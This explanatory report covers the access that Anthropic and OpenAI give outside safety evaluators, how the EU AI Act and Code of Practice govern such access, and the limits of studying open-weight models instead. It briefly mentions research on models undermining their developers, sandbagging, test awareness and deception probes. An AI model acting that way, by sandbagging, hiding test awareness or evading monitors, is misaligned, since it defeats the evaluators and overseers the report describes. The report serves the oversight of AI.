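
Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture.

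The exclusion of architecture matters for interpretability because one saved activation vector reveals the hidden dimension, and a full set reveals the number of layers. METR staff therefore couldn't freely inspect raw activations without learning some of what Anthropic wants to withhold. They could still use probe scores or word lists from Anthropic's own tools. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but generally tries to share architectural details after internal approval when there is a strong enough reason. METR might get activations that way, though the published terms don't mention them.

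Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.
2. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions.
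3. METR is in the third tier, which adds employee-like access under similar publishing rules.

The limits on publication soon affected METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are, but they still have to take METR's word for much of the reasoning.

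Similar redactions could affect a study of activations. A finding such as "a probe at layer 40 detects deception" contains an architectural detail, and the evidence for it might include more. An evaluator and a company could agree in advance to publish the probe's accuracy and error rates but not the layer number. Outsiders could then judge how well the probe worked, though they couldn't reproduce it.

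### The pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its four partners on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on the project, the partners may see saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and may speak to staff, according to the passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That general list doesn't include activations.

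Transluce has published the clearest terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work starting in early December 2026. Transluce staff will review some of OpenAI's alignment tests and transcripts and question a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read raw reasoning and use some of their own tools. The terms do not mention log-probabilities, activations or models without safeguards. Transluce can ask for more access, and will report what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

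Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, so if it found a serious fault in one, the public might not learn of it from the report. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

According to thezvi's commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the announcements at length, a team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers and whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect such behaviour. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Its listed access consists of sampling from saved versions of the model and reading transcripts and monitoring records.

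The exception is Goodfire, whose researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to monitor training and find the causes of unwanted behaviour. The Chinese outlet IT之家 reports that their access includes internal signals from training (*OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*). Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff. The Information reported that OpenAI had earlier discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The arrangement could improve OpenAI's models considerably, but it resembles specialist consulting more than an independent audit.

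The pilots fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and thezvi notes that evaluators won't have OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can't choose freely whom to interview. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Transluce's published terms support the main criticism.

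Several of these disputes are about trade secrets. Before the agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over whole reports. The companies also considered having employees watch evaluators work. That might protect secrets, but it would also show the companies which weaknesses the evaluators were looking for.

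According to thezvi, OpenAI has released data on its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity is calculated from log-probabilities, so a company can publish a useful summary of them without returning them through its API. But outsiders can't recalculate the figures for a model if its API doesn't return log-probabilities.

### What the law requires

All the arrangements above are voluntary. Unlike private evaluators, the European Commission has the legal power, under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, to evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can use this power to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether a provider complies with the law when the provider's documents are not enough to establish this. It can request access through an API or other suitable technical means, including source code, and can fine a provider that refuses.

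Article 92 is worded broadly enough to include log-probabilities and activations, though it doesn't mention either. A request would have to state its purpose and reasons. A university laboratory or a nonprofit such as METR gets no access under the article unless the Commission appoints its staff as experts.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, is more specific. According to Apollo Research, "adequate access" for a company's own evaluators under Appendix 3.4 includes the model's reasoning and, "as appropriate", its activations, gradients and logits. Charnock and colleagues report that the Code requires "appropriate" access, information and time for external evaluators. "Appropriate" may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes".

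Charnock and colleagues interpret these three phrases as corresponding to AL1, AL2 and AL3. If regulators agreed, a company could meet the lowest standard without giving outsiders any log-probabilities or activations. The researchers expect the standards to change, however. Apollo Research wants official guidelines on what counts as state-of-the-art access under Appendix 3.5, so that external evaluators can also get activations.

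The Code is clearer about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. That is about four times as long as the week outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.

Apollo Research argues that undetected test awareness in AI models could undermine California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but it doesn't cite a provision in either law that entitles evaluators to see activations or log-probabilities.

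### Can open-weight models take their place?

Researchers without a contract can study open-weight models. With the weights on their own hardware, they can calculate and change any logit, activation or gradient, and publish the method in full. NDIF offers similar access to some models for researchers who lack the hardware. Commercial hosts are less reliable, since most of the OpenRouter endpoints in the earlier survey returned no log-probabilities. Researchers can avoid that restriction by renting a server and loading the weights themselves.

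Much of the evidence that evaluators could usefully be given deeper access to closed models, including their activations, comes from research on open-weight models. Charnock and colleagues surveyed this research to identify the more innovative methods in their framework. The sandbagging game and AuditBench both used Llama 3.3 70B, and the study of rare harmful answers used five open-weight models.

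The open-weight models used in this research can be well behind the best closed ones by the time it appears. Meta released Llama 3.3 70B in December 2024, more than a year before AuditBench came out. In April 2026, NDIF was serving Llama 3.1 405B, which was then 21 months old. Newer open-weight models were available, but researchers often choose one that already has SAEs, published baselines and working code. Interpretability research therefore lags behind closed models by longer than it takes for an equally capable open model to be released.

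Brundage and colleagues define frontier systems as those whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. An open-weight model can meet that definition on benchmarks and still differ from a closed model in ways that matter for safety. For example, a model that rarely recognises when it is being tested is poorly suited to studying how test awareness affects behaviour.

Some kinds of results carry over better than others, and methods often transfer. Logprob tracking, for example, was used first on small open-weight models and then on commercial endpoints, though nobody could confirm the changes it flagged on the commercial endpoints.

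Measured rates transfer much less well between models. In the study of rare harmful answers, the rates for two open-weight models of similar size differed by a factor of four, so neither is much help in estimating the rate for GPT-6 Astra.

A probe trained on one model usually doesn't work on another. One built for a layer of Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 weights, so it can't take a vector of 2,880 numbers from gpt-oss-20b. Even models with the same hidden dimension normally represent information in different directions. An evaluator can reuse the training examples and procedure, but needs activations from the new model to refit the probe.

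Researchers cannot find a fault in a closed service by studying an open-weight model. The bugs that degraded Claude's answers in 2025 came from Anthropic's infrastructure, so experiments on Llama could not have found them. Customers could have monitored the text for changes, but tracing a fault to its cause requires access to the system that produced the answers.
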